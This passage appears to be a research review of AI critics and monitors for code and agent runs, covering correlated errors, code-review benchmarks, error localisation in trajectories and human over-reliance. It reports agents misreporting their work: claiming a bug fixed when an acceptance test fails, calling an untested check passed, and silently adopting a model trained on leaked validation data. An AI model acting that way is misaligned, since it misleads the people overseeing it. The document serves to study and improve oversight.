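Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. If that continues, switching to another company's critic will help less.

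Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated what such correlations do to a panel of ten models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. This matches the paper's estimate of 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

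Critics suffer less from this than judges who vote, because a reader benefits if even one critic states the bug. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. Claude found 56 errors in its half of the mixed pair and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, the pair should have found about

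56 + 64 − (56 × 64)/150 ≈ 96.

They found 11 fewer and missed 65, partly because some errors are hard for any reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the mixed pair's improvement over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors in this test, and less from its being a different model.

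## How do critics perform on whole repositories and in daily use?

On a 2026 benchmark built from real bugs in open-source projects, the best review agent found 72% of the bugs. It is much less clear that such agents save reviewers time. At the one company where researchers compared pull requests before and after it adopted an AI reviewer, the average time to close a pull request increased.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their code snippets were typically short and that CriticGPT could not handle several files or navigate a repository.

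### Reading beyond the change

The Codex reviewer can do both. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it navigates the code base, reasons through dependencies, and runs code and tests to check whether a change is correct. For the web shop whose bug fix loses payments, such a review might go like this:

1. The critic reads the change and finds the new rule for recognising duplicate payments, which compares only their amounts and times.
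2. It searches the repository for the code that uses this rule, and finds that payments from all customers go through it together.
3. It looks for a way the rule could fail. If two customers buy the same thing within a minute, the shop should lose the second payment.
4. It writes a short test with two customers, runs it, and checks whether both payments are still there.

A critic that sees only the sixty changed lines could find signs of the same fault, but it couldn't check whether code elsewhere already separates the payments by customer. It would risk a false alarm if it reported the fault and a missed bug if it didn't. Searching the repository lets the critic check, so wider access can improve both precision and recall.

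The fourth step is rare in practice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, published in October 2026, recorded what ten models did while reviewing changes in full repositories. They spent 75% of their turns reading and searching code and only 8% running it. Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of turns versus 6.9%), and this helped it find a few bugs that other models missed. In a review of yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the code on them. It reported that the code got an ID from only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

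To test the value of repository access, OpenAI had experienced engineers judge the correctness and importance of comments on recent commits to popular open-source projects. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 made many high-impact comments when it saw only the change, but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the repository and run code, it made more high-impact comments and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had also trained for code review, did better still.

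The evaluation doesn't separate the effect of reading the repository from that of running code, because the model gained both abilities at once. It also doesn't measure recall, because nobody knew how many bugs the commits contained. Trębacz says in her talk that even a reviewer that can read the whole repository often lacks the full environment in which the software runs.

### What OpenAI's own figures measure

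OpenAI now uses the reviewer to check every pull request in its internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues published several of OpenAI's own figures from this use, which nobody outside the company appears to have checked.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. That rate depends on how cautious OpenAI made the reviewer as well as on how many bugs the code contained.

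These comments led to an edit 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. Some of the edits surely fixed real bugs, but an author may also accept a comment because making the change is easier than working out whether the comment is true. OpenAI's developers often use Codex to help make the change, so accepting a comment may take very little effort. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* described AI comments that made no sense but sounded plausible enough that people changed the code and introduced new problems. Such comments would count as successes in OpenAI's figure.

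A correct comment may also lead to no change if the author postpones the fix or wrongly dismisses the comment. The reviewer's precision could therefore be higher or lower than 46%.

More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive. That suggests developers don't find the reviewer annoying, which matters if they are to keep using it. But the figure covers only developers who chose to react, and they can approve of a comment that sounds right but is false.

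None of these figures measures how many bugs the reviewer misses. Suppose Codex writes 1,000 pull requests and the reviewer comments on 360 of them. The other 640 might contain ten serious bugs or two hundred, and the shares of comments, code changes and positive reactions would be the same.

Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This is closer to a measure of missed bugs, but they give no number, and other changes at OpenAI could have contributed to the drop. The measure also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

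### Measuring recall with bugs from project history

To measure recall, one needs changes with known bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* takes them from the history of real projects and turns them into a benchmark named CRBugBench. The bugs come from two sources:

- **Found before merging.** A human reviewer pointed out a bug in a pull request, and the author fixed it. Starting from 1.4 million discussion threads, the team used rules, sampling and a language model to arrive at 865 such bugs.
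- **Found after merging.** Someone reported a bug later, and a developer fixed it. The team looked up which earlier pull request had last touched the lines that the fix changed. After further filtering, this gave 689 bugs.

The public benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 500 of each kind, from 98 open-source repositories. The agent receives the repository as it was at the time, with all later history removed, and reviews the pull request without being told that it contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity. Three language models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. Their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human ones on a sample of 40. In another sample of 40, the team judged 37 of the bugs to be real and detectable.

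The second group of bugs is especially useful for judging critics because, unlike the bugs in OpenAI's test of assisted reviewers, these had got past whatever human review the change received. The reviewers may have been hasty, though, rather than unable to spot them.

| Model | Bugs found before merging: first finding / top five | Bugs found after merging: first finding / top five | Findings per review |
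|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% / 80% | 36% / 64% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% / 70% | 32% / 47% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% / 66% | 30% / 49% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% / 59% | 27% / 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38% / 55% | 21% / 33% | 3.1 |

Averaged over both kinds of bug, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% in its top five findings, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%. Finding 64% of the bugs that people had missed is impressive, and is the best evidence so far that a current critic could show reviewers serious problems they would otherwise overlook.

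Part of the improvement comes from longer reviews, however. The average rose from 48% to 72% when the top five findings count, but from 36% to 42% when only the first one does. Opus 5 reported almost three times as many findings as Opus 4.6. Asking for more comprehensive reviews raised GPT-5.6 Sol's recall in the top five by about five points at similar cost, but made little difference for Opus 5, which was already reporting many findings.

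CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it can't show how many false alarms came with the extra findings. On pull requests with bugs found before merging, Opus 5 made 5.8 findings on average and included the known bug 86% of the time within its top ten. If everything else it reported were false, its precision would be about

0.86 / 5.8 ≈ 15%.

If everything else it flagged were correct, its precision would be close to 100%. The benchmark labels only one bug per pull request, so it can't narrow this range.

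The measured recall may also be too high. A bug can't be traced through the lines its fix changed if the fix only adds new lines, so the second group probably contains too few bugs caused by missing code. Those bugs seem particularly hard for critics to catch. Some of the open-source fixes may have been in the models' training data.

### A benchmark that also rates the comments

The closest thing to a precision figure for review agents comes from a smaller benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine systems on 174 pull requests from Python projects, each with one known bug that people had discovered later. Language models judged a comment useful if it identified the known bug or made some other valid suggestion. Suggestions about style could count, so nitpicks could raise a system's score.

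The two systems that found the most bugs, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found only about a third of them. Both revised their own reviews before submitting them. The GPT-5-mini system's usefulness rate was 17 points lower. Google's Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that tried it for a week might well be satisfied with its comments and never learn how many bugs it had missed.

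The exact usefulness rates are uncertain. When three developers labelled 60 of the comments, one of the judging models agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time, and pairs of developers agreed with each other between 48% and 75% of the time. Pereira and colleagues therefore trust comparisons made by the same judge more than the absolute numbers.

Most of the gap between the headline recall figures for CR-Bench (33%) and CRBugBench (72%) probably comes from CRBugBench's newer models and its easier first group of bugs. GPT-5-mini, which was tested on both, found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had found after merging. This close match is partly luck, because the tests used different bugs and gave the model different instructions.

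### Which changes do agents struggle with?

CRBugBench uses a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a change and its bug affects the chance of detection, with the other features held constant. Agents did worse on larger pull requests and on those that mixed several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration. Agents found severe bugs more easily than minor ones, and had particular trouble with usability bugs. Programming language and repository size made no clear difference.

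Two of the effects matter for cases like the web shop. The odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times higher if it was visible in the changed lines than if finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the code. If a visible bug had a 70% chance of being detected, a hidden one would have about a 47% chance. Agents also missed more new bugs in pull requests that fixed an old bug than in those that added a feature. If a bug in a new feature had a 70% chance of being detected, one in a bug fix would have about a 55% chance. The team suggests that agents may focus on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks.

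Recall fell by up to 25.5 points on another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest may be because the code requires specialised knowledge, or because the models can't have seen it in training.

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Across the six strongest models, agents opened that file in 95.6% of reviews and reported something about it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

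Sometimes the agent accepts the author's claims about the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. This weakness is worrying in a critic of AI-written work, because coding agents also write descriptions of what they have done.

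### Would people and agents together find more?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that people alone found 50% of the bugs in the benchmark, and that people and the best agent together would find 82.1%. Nobody tested such a team. The benchmark was built so that people had found exactly half of the bugs before merging, and the combined figure adds the agent's share of the other half:

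0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%.

This assumes that people would still find everything they found before, even after reading the agent's review. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues casts doubt on this, because developers who started from a GPT-4 review seemed to search less on their own. The 82.1% is better read as what a team could achieve if the agent's comments didn't affect how hard people looked.

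People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This apparent difference in strengths is a reason to keep human reviewers even where the agent finds more bugs overall.

### Does an AI reviewer save time?

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when Beko, a home appliance maker, added a GPT-4-based reviewer to its software projects. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the tool was introduced. The tool commented first, and human reviewers could still add their own comments.

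| | Time to close a pull request, before → after | Human comments per pull request, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

The small overall drop in human comments was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that the tool saved reviewers work. Cihan and colleagues think closing times may have risen because authors had more comments to deal with. The tool made 3.65 comments per pull request, more than ten times as many as people did. Authors marked 26.2% of the tool's comments as faulty, impractical or otherwise not worth acting on, or about one per pull request.

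The comparison is weaker than an experiment because the projects may have changed in other ways between the two periods. Much of the data also comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. A longer closing time isn't necessarily bad, since the author may spend it fixing real bugs. Project 2 is the hardest to interpret. Its pull requests closed in half the time and human comments fell by more than three quarters, which could mean that the tool saved reviewers effort or that they stopped checking the code.

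Developers at Beko marked 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, while 46% to 53% of comments led to code changes at OpenAI. This gap is weak evidence that Beko's tool, a GPT-4 tool from 2024, was the better reviewer. Beko required developers to label every comment, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have clicked "resolved" without changing anything. The share also ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another. Acceptance rates seem to depend heavily on local habits, so they are a poor way to compare critics.

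Developers' impressions also leave it unclear whether these tools save time. Of the 22 developers who answered Beko's survey, ten thought the tool had sped up development and only three thought it had slowed it, although closing times had risen overall. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* describes a small trial with older models in which four of nine developers said the tool saved them time.

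### What reviewers say about newer tools

A much larger survey covers tools in use in the summer of 2026. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* collected answers from 2,590 people at one large software company, 82% of whom had used AI for review themselves. They reported how often they ran into various problems:

| Problem with AI review | Share who met it at least half the time |
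|---|---|
| It missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were difficult or slow to check | 28% |

The figure for missed issues may well be too low, because respondents could report only the ones they knew about. Fewer respondents complained about inaccurate comments than about missed issues, which is what one would expect if the tools' developers put precision first, as OpenAI did.

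Even so, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. By one measure, though, those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The researchers suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, which would explain the link even if AI doesn't cause the trouble.

The most common use of AI, reported by 79% of respondents, was to understand a pull request and decide where to look, rather than to find faults. Only 23% had AI post its comments automatically, without edits, while 46% generated comments and chose which to post. Respondents also favoured having authors check their work, with or without AI, before asking a colleague to review it. Authors would then deal with many of the false alarms and nitpicks themselves. They usually know best what the code is meant to do, but they may also be the least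 inclined to doubt it.

### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is only one layer of defence. In her talk, Trębacz says OpenAI has already begun to see people rely on the reviewer to verify code. The company tracks how many issues still get through, and she says the problem isn't prominent so far. A developer at Beko expected colleagues to reason that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

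Cautious reviewers often leave no comments. Codex's reviewer, for example, leaves none on 64% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review in CRBugBench, so it would seldom produce a comment-free review for people to rely on, but they would have many more findings to check.

Over-reliance can be harmful even if the total number of bugs caught goes up. Suppose that 100 changes each contain a serious bug, that a critic catches 60 of them, and that a person reading carefully catches half of any group (all invented numbers). What happens then depends on how the person responds to the critic:

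| | Caught by the critic | Caught by the person among the remaining 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person reads as carefully as before | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| The person is half as likely to spot a bug | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| The person approves whatever the critic passes | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Without the critic, the person would have caught 50 bugs. A team that stopped reading the code would therefore still see an improvement, and might conclude that relying on the critic alone works. But nobody would be left to catch the kinds of bug the critic misses, such as those that take knowledge of the project to spot.

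Over-reliance was the only main problem raised in the 2026 survey for which respondents offered no helpful strategy. A team can at least check how reliable a clean review of its own code is. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* recommends that teams trace their past bugs to the changes that introduced them and test whether the critic finds those bugs, which would measure its recall on known bugs. To learn whether people still read carefully after a clean review, the team would have to give them changes containing bugs it knows the critic misses.

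## How well do models locate errors in the record of an agent's actions?

Models still often fail to identify the exact step at which a long run went wrong. In an August 2026 test on 86 failed coding runs averaging about 120 steps, the best method picked the same step as human annotators 24% of the time. Models do better when they are tested on whether their correction makes the run succeed. In a simulated back office, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by about 51 percentage points by changing a single action.

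The agent that fixed the web shop's double charges might have left a trajectory like this one:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the bug report, which says that customers who press the payment button twice pay twice |
| 2 | Opened the payment code and saw that each payment records a customer, an amount and a time |
| 3 | Decided to treat two payments as duplicates if they have the same amount and arrive within a minute of each other |
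| 4 | Wrote the new rule, with a misspelled variable name |
| 5 | Ran the tests, which crashed |
| 6 | Corrected the spelling |
| 7 | Ran the tests again, and all of them passed |
| 8 | Reported the bug as fixed |

The company then runs an acceptance test in which two customers buy the same thing within a minute, and one of the payments disappears.

A critic could first report that the run failed, which is easy once the acceptance test has failed but much harder at step 8, when every test has passed. A more useful critic would also identify step 3 as the critical error. Step 4 contains a mistake too, but the agent repaired it, and step 8 is only where the agent made its false claim. Finally, the critic could explain the error with evidence that a person can check, by quoting the rule from step 3 next to the payment record from step 2. Together they show that the agent had information about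 who was paying but didn't use it. A reviewer can compare the two quotations in seconds, but given only "step 3", she has to work out the problem herself.

Most tests measure only whether a model names the right step. The usual definition of that step comes from *Who&When*, a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues. A step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the rest of the run go right, would have turned failure into success. The critical error is the earliest decisive step. In the web shop example, that is step 3, even though the agent could still have saved the run by writing a better rule at step 4 or adding a test with two customers at step 7.

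*Who&When* contains 184 failed runs: 126 short ones averaging about nine steps and 58 longer ones averaging about 52. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, identified the exact step where the error occurred in only 47% of the short runs and 28% of the longer ones. Another test from 2025, *TRAIL* by Deshpande and colleagues, focuses on coding agents.

### Following an error to its effect

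Finding an error is often not enough, because failed runs contain so many. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators review 50 failed runs from *Who&When* and a similar test. The annotators found 381 errors, nearly eight per run, but only one in each run was critical. Of the other errors, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed in place but affected nothing. If a run has eight errors, a critic that finds them all and then guesses which is critical will be right one time in eight.

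TRAJDEBUG, the method that the paper proposes, therefore follows each error through the rest of the run:

1. A language model prepares three versions of every step, from detailed to very brief, so that later stages can read nearby steps closely and distant ones in outline.
2. The model looks in each step for a decision or claim that conflicts with the task instructions, with something earlier in the run, or with another part of the same step. It must quote both sides of the conflict or drop it.
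3. It groups conflicts that concern the same instruction or fact, because agents often repeat a mistake. For each group, it checks whether the agent later corrected the mistake and whether the mistake left a mark on the outcome. The mark can be an irreversible action, a lasting violation, or a repair that took up more than half of the run.
4. It compares the errors that left a mark and picks the one whose first step best explains the failure.

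In the web shop, the misspelled name would drop out at the third stage and the faulty rule would remain.

A harder case is a 49-step run by an airline's customer service agent. The customer wanted to change both flights in a reservation and, if $200 would cover it, upgrade to business class. Upgrading both would have cost $408, so the customer asked about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25 the agent offered this for $152, although the airline's rules require the same cabin on every flight in a reservation. The system then tried to charge for business class on both flights, the payment failed, and the agent kept trying other ways to pay until it handed the customer over to a person.

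TRAJDEBUG found 15 conflicts in this run and grouped them into nine errors. It ruled out five because the agent had recovered from them with little effort. The earliest of the remaining four was at step 13, where the agent forgot a $30 insurance fee, but correcting that wouldn't have made the partial upgrade possible. Two others were payment mistakes that happened only because the agent was pursuing an impossible plan. That left step 25, which the annotators had also chosen. A reviewer could confirm the diagnosis by comparing the agent's offer with the airline's rule.

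To test the method more widely, Qi and colleagues built TRAJERRBENCH, a set of 486 failed runs. It includes 400 from τ²-Bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks. Three annotators labelled each run. They saw details of the failure, such as which tests had failed, and the step that each of three language models had marked as critical. The models' choices may have anchored the annotators, as a critic's comments seem to have anchored the reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

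People also had trouble locating the critical error in the coding runs. The team kept only the 86 of 110 runs for which at least two annotators chose the same step. Even among those, two annotators agreed only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for customer service. The benchmark therefore excludes the runs in which the critical error is most open to dispute.

| Method | Customer service (400 runs) | Coding (86 runs) |
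|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted directly | 41.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted directly | 45.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted directly | 52.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted directly | 42.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B with TRAJDEBUG | 52.8% | 24.4% |

Tracking what becomes of each error seems to help. With the same underlying model, TRAJDEBUG got 40 more of the 400 customer service runs right. In coding it got 21 runs right instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Leaving out the tracking stage lowered accuracy to 46.3% in customer service and 16.3% in coding. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well in customer service with a single prompt, so a better model can make up for a simpler method.

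These scores treat a step next to the correct one as a complete miss, though it might still lead a reviewer to the error. They also don't measure the quality of the explanation. In another experiment, agents received a diagnosis of their failed run and tried again. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TRAJDEBUG's diagnoses, and to 87.3% when the same model simply looked for the error and wrote feedback. An approximate diagnosis was apparently almost as useful to an agent that could start over.

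### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the task

Agreement with annotators has two weaknesses as a measure of diagnosis. An annotator chooses one step, so a model that names another step where the run could have been saved is counted as wrong. A model can also score well by exploiting a pattern in the labels. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the tests examined.

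Their own test, published in October 2026, changes the suspected step and runs the task again. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels. A program checks the final result, so no person or language model has to judge it. For each failed run, the test goes like this:

1. The diagnosing model reads the whole run. It knows that the run failed but not why. It names one step and one action to take there instead.
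2. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action. The same agent then continues on its own. This happens five times.
3. The program restores the same state again and repeats the agent's original action, also five times.

The score is

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

The second term matters because agents sometimes succeed on another try without any help. When the program restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the comparison, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for those successes.

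In one run of 44 steps, an agent paid a customer compensation for late deliveries but sent an email that failed the check. Nine of the 13 models proposed a different email at step 43. With most of these emails, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original. The score is the change in success rate in percentage points, so these proposals scored 80. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60. Judged by step number, its diagnosis would have been only one step off, even though following it made the outcome worse.

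Rerunning is the better test of causation because it shows what happens when the suspected step changes and everything before it stays the same, which an annotator can only imagine. But it doesn't identify where a failure began. In the web shop, either a better rule at step 3 or a test with two customers at step 7 might make the run succeed. Canale and Soulis accept either answer, which makes sense if the aim is to repair the run. A developer who wants to know why the agent keeps making the mistake would also need to know that it started at step 3.

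On 62 failed runs that averaged 66 steps, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score, 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 42.9, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest at 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored 47.4 at its highest setting. Every model failed on five of the runs, possibly because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

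GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when it had to choose the last step as the error every time.

The test is narrow because its 62 runs all come from small models in one simulated business, and 41 of them come from a single model. It also requires an environment that a program can restore, which rules out most real work because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Each model writes a short diagnosis, but only its replacement action is scored, so a model can do well with an explanation that would mislead a person.

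### Stepping in during the run

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models can prevent failures. A supervising model followed each run step by step and saw every irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent carried it out. It could replace one such action per run. It didn't know how the run would end, and the team mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed.

Each of the five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 runs that were going to fail, and on only one to eight of the 25 others. Their interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, so recognising trouble seems easier than correcting it, though a supervisor may have stepped in for the wrong reason. The failing runs also came from weaker agents than most of the successful runs did, so the supervisors could have been relying on the agents' style, but an additional check found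 no sign of this.

Four models took part both as supervisors and as diagnosers. On the same 62 failing runs, their causal repair was:

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Intervention during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is statistically significant. As a supervisor, it tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent still had to make the crucial decision and could repeat its mistake. When GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the whole run afterwards, it usually corrected the mistake where it occurred. This is limited evidence, from one model in one environment, but it is a good reason not to choose a supervisor by how well it explains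 past failures.

### Which decisions should a person verify?

These tests rely on a program that can tell whether a run succeeded. Often no such program exists, and the agent has made choices that its user never asked for and might reject. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can find such choices. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

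| Part | What the monitoring model reads | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A code repository and its specification, from which the team deleted about five requirements | What the code does that the specification no longer covers, such as how it scores unanswered questions |
| SilentSwap | A specification and a repository in which the team changed five behaviours while all existing tests still pass | The changed behaviours, such as accepting similar answers where the specification demands exact ones |
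| FeedbackTrace | A real session with a coding agent, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user objected to, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up |

Only FeedbackTrace uses the record of an agent's actions. The other two parts cover what the agent's code does, which a reviewer also needs to know. Language models drafted much of the labelling, and people checked it. Two reviewers agreed on at least 92% of the items in each part.

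FeedbackTrace benefits from using objections from real users. However, like OpenAI's test of assisted reviewers, it contains only problems that people noticed on their own. Some objections also changed a requirement, which a monitor could hardly have foreseen.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise the evidence for the monitor. A program that uses no language model splits the material into small pieces and records where each came from. In a trajectory, a piece is a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. The program groups the pieces into behaviours, each with a demand, the actions taken in response and the agent's report. For the web shop, the demand is to stop double charges, the actions are the edits and test runs, and the report is that the bug is fixed. The program then groups behaviours by task and links each task to any earlier one it refers to, forming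 a graph. For code, it groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that call each other or exchange data. The monitor reads these groups instead of one long log and can trace every piece back to its source.

Here are the scores of three models without and with the graph, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Requirements left out | Location of changed code | Decision the user objected to |
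|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 |

The first column combines precision and recall. The second measures the overlap between the lines the model reported and the changed lines. The third uses grades from two language models, which marked each answer as a full match (1), a partial match (0.5) or a miss (0).

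The graph helped more with finding the changed code than with understanding it, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score for describing the changes correctly stayed at 0.60. On FeedbackTrace, the team examined the failures of three models that used the graph and found that the model had the relevant evidence every time. Similarly, the review agents on CRBugBench had usually opened the file containing the bug they missed.

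GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 ran with reasoning switched off, and Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning, so the scores probably understate what these models can do. However, the task was easier than real monitoring because every FeedbackTrace example contained a decision that needed checking, and the monitor's instructions included this fact. The scores therefore don't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a user when no decision needed checking.

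### Five research tasks

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for OpenAI's Codex. They recreated five documented problems in automated research and ran Codex on each, once with the review and once without.

| Problem | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| The plan reports accuracy and recall but doesn't say which matters more | Chose accuracy, although recall fell from 100% to 33%, and explained this afterwards | Asked the user, who chose accuracy |
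| After an error, a backup method changes how a comparison uses random numbers | Didn't mention the change | Restored the original procedure and repeated the run |
| Some extra training data comes from the data meant for validation | Adopted the new model for an apparent gain of 3.3 points | Reported the leak and kept the old model |
| A check of an outside service passes because the program reuses a stored response | Reported the check as passed | Said that the live connection remained untested |
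| One optimiser gets 167 training runs' worth of tuning and the other a single run | Recommended the first as the better optimiser | Said that unequal tuning might explain the difference |

These are realistic problems, and a user would want to know about all of them. The third is especially easy to miss because the agent's record shows just an improved score. Only 8 of the 80 extra samples came from the validation data, and the review found them by tracing the samples' origins.

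But with one run per condition, some of the differences could be chance. On a second attempt, Codex might have noticed the leak without the review or missed it with the review. The team also picked tasks with a known problem of the kind the review looks for, so the cases can't show how often the review would find problems in ordinary work or raise false alarms.

The cases also don't show that the graph was responsible for the results. The review also stopped Codex at fixed points, gave it a checklist and required it to inspect evidence before reporting. A checklist alone might have worked as well. Codex was reviewing its own work, so the cases don't show how a separate critic would perform or whether its reports would improve a person's judgement.

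### Critics that know the answer

A critic's performance also depends on the information it is given about the task. A critic with *privileged information* is given something the agent didn't have, such as a reference solution or the success criteria. Developers can provide this during training, but someone reviewing new work rarely has it.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (October 2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, measured how much this matters when critiques are used for training. Gemma 4 31B reviewed the runs of smaller agents on airline and retail tasks. For every action it considered wrong, it wrote a critique and a corrected action, and the agents then trained on both. In one version, the critic also saw the reference actions, a description of what the simulated customer wanted and the evaluation criteria. The team then tested the trained agents without a critic.

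| Agent | Success before training | Trained by a critic without privileged information | Trained by a critic with privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |

Giving the critic privileged information raised the trained agents' success rates by 7.5 points on average. Detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake mattered less. Removing them from the critic with privileged information lowered success rates by an average of 2.7 points. The critic without privileged information still helped all three agents, so its critiques can't have been mostly wrong. However, the agents' success rates measure the accuracy of the critiques only indirectly. The reference may also have improved the corrected actions, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from any improvement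 in the critiques.

A more direct comparison is possible with the figures that Qi and colleagues report for TRAJERRBENCH. Three of the models they tested had also suggested critical steps to the annotators. For those suggestions, the models had seen the full task specification and the details of the failure. In the test itself, they knew only that the run had failed. The table shows how often they named the step in the final label:

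| Model | Customer service: with details / without | Coding: with details / without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53% / 42% | 56% / 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% / 45% | 49% / 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% / 53% | 31% / 17% |

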